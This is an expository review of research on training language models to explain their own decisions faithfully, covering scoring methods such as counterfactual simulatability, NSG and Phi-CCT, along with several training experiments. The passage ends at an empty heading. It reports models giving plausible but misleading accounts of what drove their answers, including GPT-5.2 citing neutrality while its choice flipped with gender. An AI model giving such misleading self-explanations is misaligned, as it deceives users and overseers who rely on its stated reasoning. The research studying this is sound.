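# Training Language Models to Give Faithful Explanations of Their Own Decisions

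## What makes an explanation faithful and how it is scored

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that have learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. When asked why they gave an answer, they nearly always give a reason. Researchers use the term self-explanation for a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer or how it behaves. Self-explanations read well, but they often don't match what led the model to its answer. Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups tried to reduce this mismatch through training, which adjusts a model's internal parameters, so that explanations and behavior would agree better.

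With accurate explanations, a doctor could learn whether a patient's age determined a model's diagnosis, and an employer could learn whether a screening model reacted to an applicant's gender. Some proposals for supervising AI systems also depend on people finding problems by reading a model's stated reasoning, which cannot work if this differs from the model's actual reasoning.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, give an example of an unfaithful explanation. A user asks a model whether sparrows can fly, and the model answers yes, explaining that all birds can fly. The user then asks whether penguins can fly, and the model answers no. Both answers are correct, but the explanation is wrong about birds and also about the model. If the model had been applying the rule "all birds can fly" without exceptions,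 it would have said that penguins can fly.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons the model never used, and has no way to know it.

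They concluded from this that people's opinions of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. A person who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also ruled out comparing explanations with the correct answers to the task, because models make mistakes, and a faithful explanation of a mistake describes how the model made it, however odd the explanation looks.

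Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation of a few sentences loses information about a very complicated process, so a determined critic can always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the process. They asked instead for measures of how faithful explanations are for a particular model and task. The training experiments all use graded scores of this kind.

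Self-explanations also differ in when the model writes them. A chain of thought is reasoning text written before the answer, while a post-hoc explanation is written after it. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, distinguish causal faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the reasoning text) from explanatory faithfulness (whether the text describes what decided the answer). A post-hoc explanation cannot be causally faithful, because the model has already answered, but it can still accurately describe what decided the answer.

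### Predicting the model's answers from its explanation

Nobody can yet read a large model's reasoning from its parameters and compare it with the model's explanation, so researchers test faithfulness through behavior. They give the model changed versions of an input, called counterfactual inputs, and check whether its answers change in the way its explanation would lead a reader to expect. Counterfactual simulatability is how well a person or another model, called the simulator, can predict the model's answers on these inputs after reading the explanation.

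In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a procedure for explanations in free prose. One of their cases shows the steps.

1. The model answers a question and explains itself. GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork, and a BLT contains bacon.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes related questions that the explanation ought to settle, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
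3. The simulator infers the model's answer to each new question from the explanation. Here the inference is plainly yes. If the explanation settles nothing about a question, the experimenters drop that question.
4. The model answers the new questions itself, and the experimenters compare. GPT-4 answered no.

An explanation's precision is the share of remaining questions on which the simulator's inference matches the model's real answer. GPT-4's account of Moroccan food is more worrying than the sparrow case because nothing in it was false or illogical, yet a reader would have come away with a false belief about GPT-4.

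Chen and colleagues tested whether precision was a meaningful measure by forcing a model to justify answers it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4 percent to 38.2 percent. On yes-or-no questions that need several steps of general knowledge, GPT-3.5's explanations reached about 77 percent precision. GPT-4 reached 81.1 percent with a chain of thought and 83.9 percent with post-hoc explanations. The researchers had expected the chain of thought to do better, but they found no clear difference across their two tasks.

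Chen and colleagues' most consequential finding is that the plausibility of an explanation had almost no relation to its precision. Human raters scored the same explanations for how convincing they were, and those ratings correlated with precision at only 0.012. Noisy ratings cannot account for this, since the raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.388. If this result holds generally, there is no reason to expect that training a model to please readers will make its explanations more faithful. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4, used as the simulator, agreed with human simulators about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Agreement was only moderate in both cases, but it was good enough to suggest that a program could do the scoring, which matters because training needs far more predictions than anyone could pay people to make.

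*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) tests explanations without a simulator by having the model write the counterfactual input. In the paper's example, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, rejects a job candidate with a biology degree. Asked to edit at most five words of the résumé so that the answer becomes yes, it changes the degree to computer science. The experimenters then submit the edited résumé in a fresh session, and the explanation passes if the model now says yes. Results varied a good deal with the model, the task and the form of explanation, so a pass on one task was poor evidence of faithfulness on another.

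### Normalized simulatability gain

Precision has a hole in it. Suppose a model gives the same answer to most questions in some family. A simulator who ignores the explanation and repeats the model's first answer will be right most of the time, and the explanation will collect the credit. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with this by having the simulator predict twice. The first time it sees the original question, the model's answer and the counterfactual question. The second time it also sees the explanation. Normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible:

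NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the simulator is right on 70 percent of questions without the explanation and 94 percent with it, the gain is 0.24 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. If another explanation raises the simulator's accuracy from 90 percent to 94, its NSG is only 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40, although precision would be 94 percent for both explanations. An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged scores zero, and one that lowers it from 70 percent to 64 scores −0.20.

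The division makes the score unstable when the simulator already does very well unaided, because the denominator is then tiny. With 100 questions and an unaided accuracy of 98 percent, one extra correct guess raises NSG by 0.50.

The score also depends on who does the guessing. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared predictions with and without explanations for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, using both people and language models as simulators. Explanations helped both. But post-hoc explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker simulator model by 31.5 percentage points on average and that of a stronger one by only 15.6, because the stronger model already predicted well without them. Chains of thought gave gains of 30.2 and 14.9 points, so the order again made little difference. These are raw gains, without the division, and they also varied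 with how the experimenters altered the questions. Gains from different experiments are therefore hard to compare unless the simulator and the questions are the same.

### Influence and mention

A narrower kind of test inserts a single factor into the input, then records whether it changed the answer (influence) and whether the explanation names it (mention).

Siegel and colleagues give two examples from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B, which had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the first, a teacher warns her students in a museum, and the model judged the claim that she wanted them to enjoy a field trip to be neutral, meaning neither implied nor contradicted. When the experimenters changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the model changed its verdict to contradiction and cited the added word in its explanation. In the second, they changed a building to a "greyish" building,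 and the model went from undecided to concluding that an older man sweeping the ground nearby was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the greyish building. Few people would guess that a building's color mattered, so a reader would be unlikely to notice the omission without running the test.

An older version, the Counterfactual Test, looked only at insertions that changed the answer and counted how often the explanation mentioned them. A model can get a perfect score by copying the entire input into every explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replaced the count with the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), a correlation that covers all insertions and uses the model's probabilities for each possible answer. Siegel and colleagues simplified this to Phi-CCT, which uses phi, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, to compare whether an insertion changed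 the answer with whether the explanation mentioned it. Phi-CCT accounts for 92 percent of the variance in the CCT and doesn't need the probabilities, which many companies do not release.

Here is an invented example with 200 insertions, of which half changed the answer.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | a = 80 | b = 20 |
| Did not change the answer | c = 20 | d = 80 |

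Phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = (6,400 − 400) / 10,000 = 0.60

If the model names every insertion, whatever its effect, the right-hand column is empty, so b and d are both 0 and ad − bc is 0. If it never names an insertion, the left-hand column is empty and ad − bc is again 0. The denominator is also 0 in both cases, so the correlation is strictly undefined, but Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) count it as zero in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. If the model names 70 percent of insertions at random, each row splits into 70 and 30, and the score is exactly 0 with a nonzero denominator. Siegel and colleagues prove that if mention carries no information about influence, the expected score cannot rise above zero.

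Phi-CCT also has weaknesses. Its score depends on how often insertions change the answer, and random insertions seldom do. On one common-sense dataset, only 1.4 percent of them changed Qwen's answer. If a model still mentions 80 percent of influential insertions and 20 percent of the others, as in the table, but only 10 insertions in 1,000 are influential, its score drops from 0.60 to 0.15. Rare influence thus favors terse explanations, because false mentions lower the score more than missed ones. The test also doesn't measure what role the explanation gives the inserted word. An explanation that names "greyish" in passing, without giving it a role in the decision, still counts as a mention.

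### How models scored in early 2026

Until Mayne and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the best-known tests planted a cue in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors some option, and checked whether a model that followed the cue admitted it. By 2025 the strongest models had largely stopped following such cues, which left little to measure. In a summary for the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped the test for its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model.

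One experiment used real records instead of planted cues. A model reads a description of a patient, an employee or a bank customer, makes a yes-or-no prediction and explains it. The counterfactual input is another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. This similarity avoids a problem in earlier tests, where the counterfactual could introduce something unrelated to the original question. For example, after the model had compared the weights of a pea and a hummingbird, the next question might ask whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. A simulator can get that wrong just because it lacks the model's estimate of the bill's weight. The experiment used 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets, with five other language models as simulators.

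All 18 models in the study, tested as their developers released them, produced explanations that helped the simulators. NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, which corresponds to raw gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, so the best explanations corrected roughly a third of the simulators' errors. NSG also varied widely by subject, from 42.8 percent on diabetes records to 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas about who should die in a traffic accident. A smaller part of the shortfall from 100 percent comes from models answering the same question differently on different tries, which no explanation could help predict. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues put the maximum NSG possible given this randomness at 77.8 percent, while the measured value was 35.6 percent.

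The experimenters call an explanation highly misleading if it led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. The share of such explanations ranged from 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 percent for the very small Qwen3-0.6B, and was 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2. In one traffic dilemma given to GPT-5.2, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it would take no active measures. When the experimenters swapped the genders, it swerved, again killing the men.

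An explanation might help a simulator simply because it is sensible, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The researchers interpret this as a sign of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. But the advantage is small, and explanations from other models provided most of the same benefit. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 percent with another model's.

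### Training against the score

Models' explanations have room for improvement, and a model can train on a score that a program can compute. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which trainers collect inputs together with the outputs they want and adjust the model's parameters to make those outputs more likely. For explanations, the wanted outputs are hard to obtain. A word that changes one model's answer may not change another's, so, as Cheah and colleagues point out, no fixed collection of correct explanations can serve for all models. The trainers have to measure the model first and build the examples from the results.

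Reinforcement learning does not require example answers for the model to copy. The model writes outputs, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The program can rerun the counterfactual test at every step, so the reward can reflect the model's current behavior as training changes it.

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, then adjusts each output's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of four explanations earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the adjusted values are +1 and −1. The model's parameters are then updated to make the explanations with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing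 from that prompt.

None of these methods determines by itself whether training will change the model's explanation or its behavior. The model in the sparrow example could learn to say that most birds can fly but penguins cannot, or it could keep saying that all birds can fly and start answering that penguins can too. Chen and colleagues, whose paper includes that example, show one case where training made the explanation more precise and another where it left the explanation unchanged and altered the answers to related questions. *Self-CTRL* (2026) formally separates explanation training, which updates what the model says about itself to predict its existing behavior, from behavior training, which updates what the model does to match what it says. Behavior training would be absurd in the penguin case, but if a hiring model falsely claims to disregard gender, most people would rather see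 its behavior change.

The scores cannot distinguish these outcomes. In the table above, 20 insertions changed the answer and went unmentioned. Phi-CCT rises from 0.60 to 0.82 whether training teaches the model to mention them (moving them from b to a) or stops them from changing the answer while they still go unmentioned (moving them from b to d). Finding out which happened requires comparing the model's answers before and after training.

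## Explanation-consistency fine-tuning

As early as 2020, researchers had trained smaller models to write explanations that made the models' answers easier to predict (Hase and Potts, 2026, *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*). In January 2024, Chen and colleagues published the first method of this kind for large language models, which they called explanation-consistency fine-tuning (EC fine-tuning). The models they used are now long out of date, but the method's training data make it unusually easy to see how a score can rise without the explanations becoming more accurate.

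### The data recipe

Chen and colleagues wanted to train a model whose answers to related questions match what a reader would expect from its explanation. They built the training data in two steps, starting from questions that already had explanations.

1. GPT-4 reads a question with its explanation and writes ten related yes-or-no questions that the explanation ought to settle. In one of the examples in the prompt, the explanation is that the Palace of Westminster is a building and buildings cannot tell time. A suitable follow-up question is whether the White House can tell time.
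2. Claude-2, a model from Anthropic, receives the original question and explanation together with one follow-up question. If the explanation doesn't settle the follow-up, Claude-2 replies that the answer is unknown. Otherwise it gives an answer and its reasoning, both in agreement with the first explanation but without referring to it.
3. The researchers fine-tune LLaMA-2-13B, the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, on the follow-up questions and Claude-2's explanations and answers.

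They used two different models to write the data because language models tend to favor their own outputs.

The prompt for the second step instructed Claude-2 to stick to the first explanation even where its claims were wrong. One example starts from the claim that Asian black bears can use chopsticks because they are omnivores and omnivores can use chopsticks. The target answer to the follow-up question is that pigs can use chopsticks too. Chen and colleagues describe the sparrow case in the same way. If the first explanation was that all birds can fly, the training answer should be that penguins can fly.

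This makes more sense given how they scored the model. Their consistency score is the same measure as precision, and it does not depend on whether the follow-up answer is true. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that a correct answer can therefore count against an explanation.

### What training changed in the scores

The training questions came from StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that need several steps of reasoning, and from two collections of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. Chen and colleagues made two datasets from MedQA. The follow-up questions in MedQA-Sim are about diagnosis and treatment, like the original questions, while those in MedQA-Diff are about medical facts derived from the original questions. The researchers tested the model on new questions from these four datasets and on seven datasets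 it had not seen in training.

| Average score, in percent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, four training datasets | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Consistency, seven unseen datasets | 76.1 | 79.4 |
| Consistency on rephrased questions, unseen datasets | 73.7 | 77.1 |
| Accuracy, four training datasets | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Accuracy, seven unseen datasets | 66.5 | 68.8 |

Chen and colleagues report relative gains in consistency of 10.0 percent on the training datasets and 4.5 percent on the unseen ones. MedQA-Diff had the largest gain, from 60.8 to 73.1, and StrategyQA rose by 7.8 points. The other two training datasets gained only about 3 points each, no more than the average gain on the unseen datasets. Gains on the seven unseen datasets were modest but even, ranging from 2.7 to 4.5 points.

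The results were much less even for rephrased questions, which GPT-4 wrote by paraphrasing the originals. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Chen and colleagues' table shows consistency on rephrasings falling from 73.9 to 72.3, although they write that every dataset improved on both types of follow-up question. The drop could be chance, since the two figures have standard errors of 1.1 and 1.3. Two other datasets gained only 0.1 and 0.2 points. About half of the total improvement came from PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, where consistency rose from 70.2 to 81.9.

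Chen and colleagues also checked how much the consistency score depends on how they measure it. They varied the format of the explanation, the model that wrote the follow-up questions and that model's prompt. Across 14 variants, the score ranged from 82.9 to 88.8, which they consider quite stable. That range is wider than the average gain on unseen datasets, but it doesn't undermine their comparison of the model before and after training, which uses the same set-up for both. They also found no significant correlation between consistency and explanation length, so the model could not have raised its score just by writing more or less.

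### The cost in accuracy

Even with training answers like the one about pigs and chopsticks, the method did not make the model less accurate on average. But accuracy fell on three of the seven unseen datasets: from 78.9 to 74.9 on OBQA, from 79.2 to 76.3 on ARC-Easy, and from 71.4 to 68.7 on the medical part of MMLU. LLaMA-2 had been most accurate on these three before training. With standard errors of about 2 points, any one of the falls could be due to chance.

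Chen and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.001) between gains in consistency and gains in accuracy. They take this as a sign that EC fine-tuning does something different from ordinary task fine-tuning.

In another experiment, LLaMA-2-13B wrote the training data itself, without help from stronger models, and was then trained on it. On StrategyQA, consistency rose by 4.4 percent in relative terms, compared with about 10 percent with data from GPT-4 and Claude-2. Accuracy fell by 5.4 percent, whereas it had risen slightly with the stronger models' data. One likely reason is that text from GPT-4 and Claude-2 contained facts that LLaMA-2 lacked, so training on it taught facts as well as consistency. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, but it gives reason to doubt that consistency training alone made the model more accurate.

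The training also improved consistency mainly on questions that the model answered correctly, where it rose by 5.7 percent in relative terms. On questions the model got wrong, consistency rose by only 1.2 percent, and for wrong answers on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, it fell by 5.6 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model often errs on questions beyond its ability, where it invents explanations that don't fit together. The training would therefore have done little to help someone find out why a model made a mistake.

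However, an inconsistent explanation became a slightly better sign that the answer was wrong. The correlation between an explanation's consistency and the answer's correctness rose from 0.099 to 0.185, which is still weak.

### Better explanations or different answers

To see what the training rewards, write *e* for the explanation of the first question and *q* for a follow-up question. Let s(*e*, *q*) be the answer that a simulator expects after reading *e*, and m(*q*) the answer that the model gives. Then:

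consistency = share of follow-up questions for which s(*e*, *q*) = m(*q*)

The recipe is behavior training, because it moves m(*q*) toward the explanation. Each training example pairs a follow-up question with Claude-2's answer, which is an estimate of s(*e*, *q*), and fine-tuning makes LLaMA-2 more likely to give that answer. Explanation training would instead hold m(*q*) fixed and look for an explanation whose predictions match it. The trainers would then have to put the follow-up questions to LLaMA-2 and record its answers, a step the recipe doesn't include.

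LLaMA-2's explanations can change too, because it also learns from Claude-2's reasoning. For example, it may start citing specific facts. But nothing in the data trains it to accurately describe how it had been answering.

In the first of Chen and colleagues' two examples, a user asks whether a fourth season of the television series *The Flash* is being made. Before training, the model explained that the series had run for three seasons and that TV shows are typically cancelled after three. This explanation had a consistency of 0.00, meaning the model's answers contradicted it on every follow-up question. After training, the model explained that the network had renewed *The Flash* for a seventh season, and consistency rose to 0.74. Chen and colleagues say the explanation became more precise and stopped overgeneralizing.

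That is true of the text, but the example doesn't clearly isolate the effect of explanation training. The old explanation implies that there will be no fourth season and the new one implies that there will, so the model's answer to the original question probably changed too. If it did, the new explanation may be better without explaining the old answer any better.

The second example is clearer. When asked whether the film *Age of Ultron* comes after *Winter Soldier*, the model gave the same release dates, 2015 and 2014, before and after training. The only visible difference is that the trained model used the films' full titles. Yet consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95, meaning the model went from contradicting its own dates on almost every follow-up question to almost never doing so. Chen and colleagues say that the explanation stayed the same here while the model's predictions on related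 questions changed.

The model gave the right dates but got the order wrong, and training appears to have corrected that fault. In the chopsticks example, the same process would spread an error from bears to pigs. The consistency score counts both changes as improvements, so a separate accuracy check is needed to tell them apart.

Chen and colleagues also did not compare predictions made with and without the explanation, as Hong and Roth did. This comparison matters most for rephrased questions, because a reader would expect the same answer to a paraphrase whatever the explanation said. The rise from 73.7 to 77.1 may just mean that the model had begun to answer more consistently.

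### Why the claim is consistency

Chen and colleagues call consistency, plausibility and faithfulness orthogonal measures, and they do not claim to have made explanations more faithful.

An explanation can be consistent without being faithful. Suppose a model decides on loans by the applicant's postcode but always cites income. If the applicants from favored postcodes are also the ones with high incomes in every follow-up question, a reader who believes the explanation will predict each decision correctly. The explanation would still be false, and the reader would discover this only from a case where income and postcode would lead to different decisions.

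*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that Parcalabescu and Frank made a broader version of this objection in 2024. They argued that the usual tests of faithfulness measure only self-consistency, because these tests compare a model's outputs with one another and don't check whether the same internal computations produce the explanation and the answer. The objection is stronger once a model has been trained on the test, since training can make the outputs agree in ways that have little to do with how the model decides.

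"Orthogonal" nevertheless seems too strong. As the sparrow case shows, inconsistency is evidence against faithfulness, even though consistency is only weak evidence for it.

A later experiment measured both consistency and faithfulness after training, but defined consistency differently. In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (2025), Zhao and Daumé III scored how strongly an explanation supports the model's answer, and found that more than 62 percent of explanations lacked this support. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Consistency improved by 43.1 to 292.3 percent, depending on the model, while faithfulness improved by at most 9.7 percent. These percentages come from different scales and aren't directly comparable, but large gains in consistency didn't guarantee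 large gains in faithfulness.

### Later versions of the idea

Researchers who took up the idea after 2024 mostly changed the training signal instead of repeating the experiment on newer models. *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (2024) also uses follow-up questions, but to improve reasoning. The model writes several chains of thought for a question, and the trainers select among them by checking whether the answer is correct and testing the reasoning on follow-up questions. Hase and Potts, who name EC fine-tuning as one of the two methods most similar to their own, score an explanation against the model's real answers on counterfactual inputs.

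Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, also took their signal from the behavior of the model they were training. They wanted a post-hoc explanation to depend on the same words in the question as the answer did. To estimate which words mattered, they mainly used a technique called LIME. It blanks out different words in 500 altered copies of the question, records how probable the model's original answer is for each copy, and estimates every word's importance from the results. Admoni and colleagues did the same for the explanation, then compared the two rankings of words with Spearman's rank correlation:

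ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. With four words, identical rankings give a correlation of 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If only the top two words swap ranks, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

For each question, the model wrote five explanations, and the ones with the highest and lowest correlations formed a pair for DPO. In one case, the model had chosen "windy", mainly because of words such as "sails". An explanation that wind fills the sails had a correlation of 0.25, while one that focused on calm seas had a correlation of 0.08.

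Admoni and colleagues also ran a control that the EC experiment lacked. They had the original model answer and the trained model explain, to measure how much the explanations improve when the answers cannot change. The table gives the average correlation, multiplied by 100, for two Llama models on common-sense questions (ECQA) and school science questions (ARC-Easy).

| | Original model does both | Original answers, trained explains | Trained model does both |
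|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ECQA | 18.2 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 12.0 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ECQA | 22.5 | 22.7 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Easy | 20.7 | 21.5 | 23.2 |

For the larger model, nearly all of the gain appeared when the trained model explained the original model's answers, so the explanations themselves had moved closer to what drove those answers. For the smaller model, most of the gain appeared only when the trained model also produced the answers. Its accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 percent, which suggests that it answered about as well as before but relied on somewhat different words. Admoni and colleagues attribute the weaker results with the original model's answers to a mismatch between an untrained answerer and a trained explainer. On either interpretation, part of the smaller model's improvement depended on a change in how it answered.

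The improvements are small, and the correlations remain low even after training. On a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, the average correlation of the worst explanations only went from 10.83 to 10.87. The results also depend on how importance is measured. Training with LIME did little to improve scores based on a different method, which estimates a word's importance from the model's gradients (how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input). On ECQA, the two methods ranked the same explanation best of five only about 20 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance. It is therefore hard to say that the trained explanations name what drove the answer by both measures.

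Supervised fine-tuning on only the best explanations, which is closer to how Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA-2, made the results worse. On ECQA, the larger model's average fell from 18.2 to 10.7. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the model needs training on bad explanations alongside good ones.

Admoni and colleagues computed the word rankings once, from the original model. Training then changed the model, so the rankings may no longer match the words its answers depend on. They considered recalculating the rankings at each step, but judged that this would take a lot of computation and might make training unstable.

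## Training models to report the weights behind their choices

Admoni and colleagues could only estimate which words had driven an answer. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by training OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to preferences the researchers had drawn at random. They then asked the models to state those preferences as numbers.

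*Training Language Models to Give Faithful Explanations of Their Own Decisions* adapts its method from *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025). That paper found that a model fine-tuned on risky economic choices can describe itself as risk-seeking, even though the training examples never describe the behavior. A model is much more likely to guess one broad label like this correctly than to guess hundreds of numbers.

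### Installing the preferences

Plunkett and colleagues created 100 decision settings, each with its own character, product and set of five attributes. In one, Jason Bourne chooses between central vacuum systems that differ in suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 choices that followed these weights. The training data did not include the weights.

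The characters keep the settings apart and avoid a conflict with earlier training, in which models may have learned to deny having preferences. In a later summary of their work, Plunkett and colleagues mention getting similar results without using characters.

In an invented example with three attributes instead of five, Macbeth is choosing between two condos. Dividing the difference between the condos on each attribute by that attribute's full range puts the attributes on a common scale.

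| | Range | Condo A | Condo B | Scaled difference | Installed weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area (m²) | 50 to 150 | 120 | 80 | +0.4 | +60 | +24 |
| Natural light (points) | 0 to 10 | 8 | 3 | +0.5 | −80 | −40 |
| Ceiling height (m) | 2.4 to 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 | −0.2 | +30 | −6 |

The contributions add up to −22. A negative total favors condo B, so Macbeth chooses it. Most people would prefer condo A, which is larger and brighter, but this Macbeth strongly dislikes light. The training example contains only the two condos and the answer "B", so the model has to learn the preference from many such examples.

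It may not learn the weights exactly, so the researchers also estimate the weights that the model uses. They have it make new choices and apply logistic regression, which finds the weights β that best fit those choices:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + β₅d₅

Each d is the scaled difference on one attribute. The estimated weights correlated with the installed ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues think the deviations reflect common-sense preferences that the models already had, such as liking large condos.

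In a separate session, the model sees a pair of options and reports how heavily it weighted each attribute, again from −100 to 100. Suppose that the weights estimated from Macbeth's choices are +60, −90 and +30, and the model reports +70, −10 and −30. With *e* for the estimated weights, *s* for the stated ones and bars for averages, the correlation is:

r = Σ(e − ē)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(e − ē)² × Σ(s − s̄)²) = 4,200 / √(12,600 × 5,600) = 0.50

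This report is about right on floor area, but it greatly understates Macbeth's dislike of light and wrongly shows a preference for low ceilings. If the model reported +80, −50 and −30, the correlation would be 0.76, even though the ceiling weight would still have the wrong sign. When all attributes from all test settings were pooled into one correlation, the real models scored close to 0.50 before training on reports and close to 0.76 after.

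Correlation also stays the same when all the numbers are rescaled or shifted together. A report of +80, +5 and +65 would have a correlation of 1, even though it describes the dislike of light as a slight liking.

### Accuracy before and after training

When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had learned only to make the choices, the weights they reported already correlated with the weights behind their choices, at 0.54 and 0.50 respectively. Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models again on examples of accurate reports from 50 of the settings and tested them on the other 50. They call this introspection training but leave open whether the models introspect. It is clearly explanation training, because the examples contain only reports.

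The researchers also tested whether the training helped with preferences they had not installed. They trained the models on reports from all 100 settings, then tested them on 100 new settings that had not appeared in any fine-tuning, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. In these new settings, the models relied on their existing beliefs about what the character would want.

| Correlation between reported and estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
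|---|---|---|
| Installed preferences, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Installed preferences, after training on reports from other settings | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For existing preferences, the 95 percent interval for the overall improvement was 0.21 to 0.35. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

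The improvement on existing preferences matters most in practice, since nobody installs a deployed model's preferences by hand, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. A model that assumes Jean Valjean wants cheap cereal may choose the cheap one and report a heavy weight on price without using any knowledge of how it chose. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, saw signs of this in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. All but the smallest reported their weights better than chance before any fine-tuning, and Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports.

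A higher correlation could also mean that the choices had moved toward the reports. Plunkett and colleagues say that fine-tuning left the existing preferences unchanged, and their statistical appendix covers weights estimated from choices before and after the training on reports. This is worth checking because training on self-descriptions can change a model's behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), four models fine-tuned on records of their own measured behavior learned to predict themselves, but the fine-tuning also altered that behavior, so an accurate prediction could describe how a model used to behave. The gains were also confined to the kinds of questions in the training data, whereas Plunkett and colleagues found transfer to new characters and products. But these new settings used the same two prompts and the same kind of decision, and Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether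 the training helps models report on anything else.

### What installed weights buy and what they cost

Because the experimenters installed the weights themselves, they can measure how wrong a report is about each attribute. They couldn't do this for the reasons behind a medical diagnosis or a moral judgment. Common sense is also useless for guessing the weights, because they are drawn at random and a character is as likely to dislike natural light as to like it.

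The drawback is that the decisions are artificial. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between goods and services is not the most important thing language models do. The preferences are also unusually simple, since each attribute counts separately and in proportion to its size. In a real medical decision, a patient's age might matter only in combination with a particular symptom.

The report prompt also names all five attributes, so the model only has to give a weight for each one and doesn't have to identify what influenced its choice. Qwen2.5-72B failed to identify an influence when its verdict changed because of a "greyish" building that its explanation left out. A model could become very good at reporting weights for a given list and still omit an influence that isn't on it.

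Numbers are a poor way for models to report on themselves. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' stated confidence clusters in a narrow, high range and matches the probabilities they assign to their answers only weakly or moderately. Some of the error before training may therefore come from models' difficulty putting preferences into numbers. Some of the improvement may come from learning to use the scale rather than from better self-knowledge, and Plunkett and colleagues' correlations cannot distinguish the two.

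The estimated weights also summarize the model's choices, not the computation behind them. Two models could make the same choices through different computations, and the regression would give both the same weights. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) group the experiment with work on whether models can describe features of their outputs.

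### How else the models could have known

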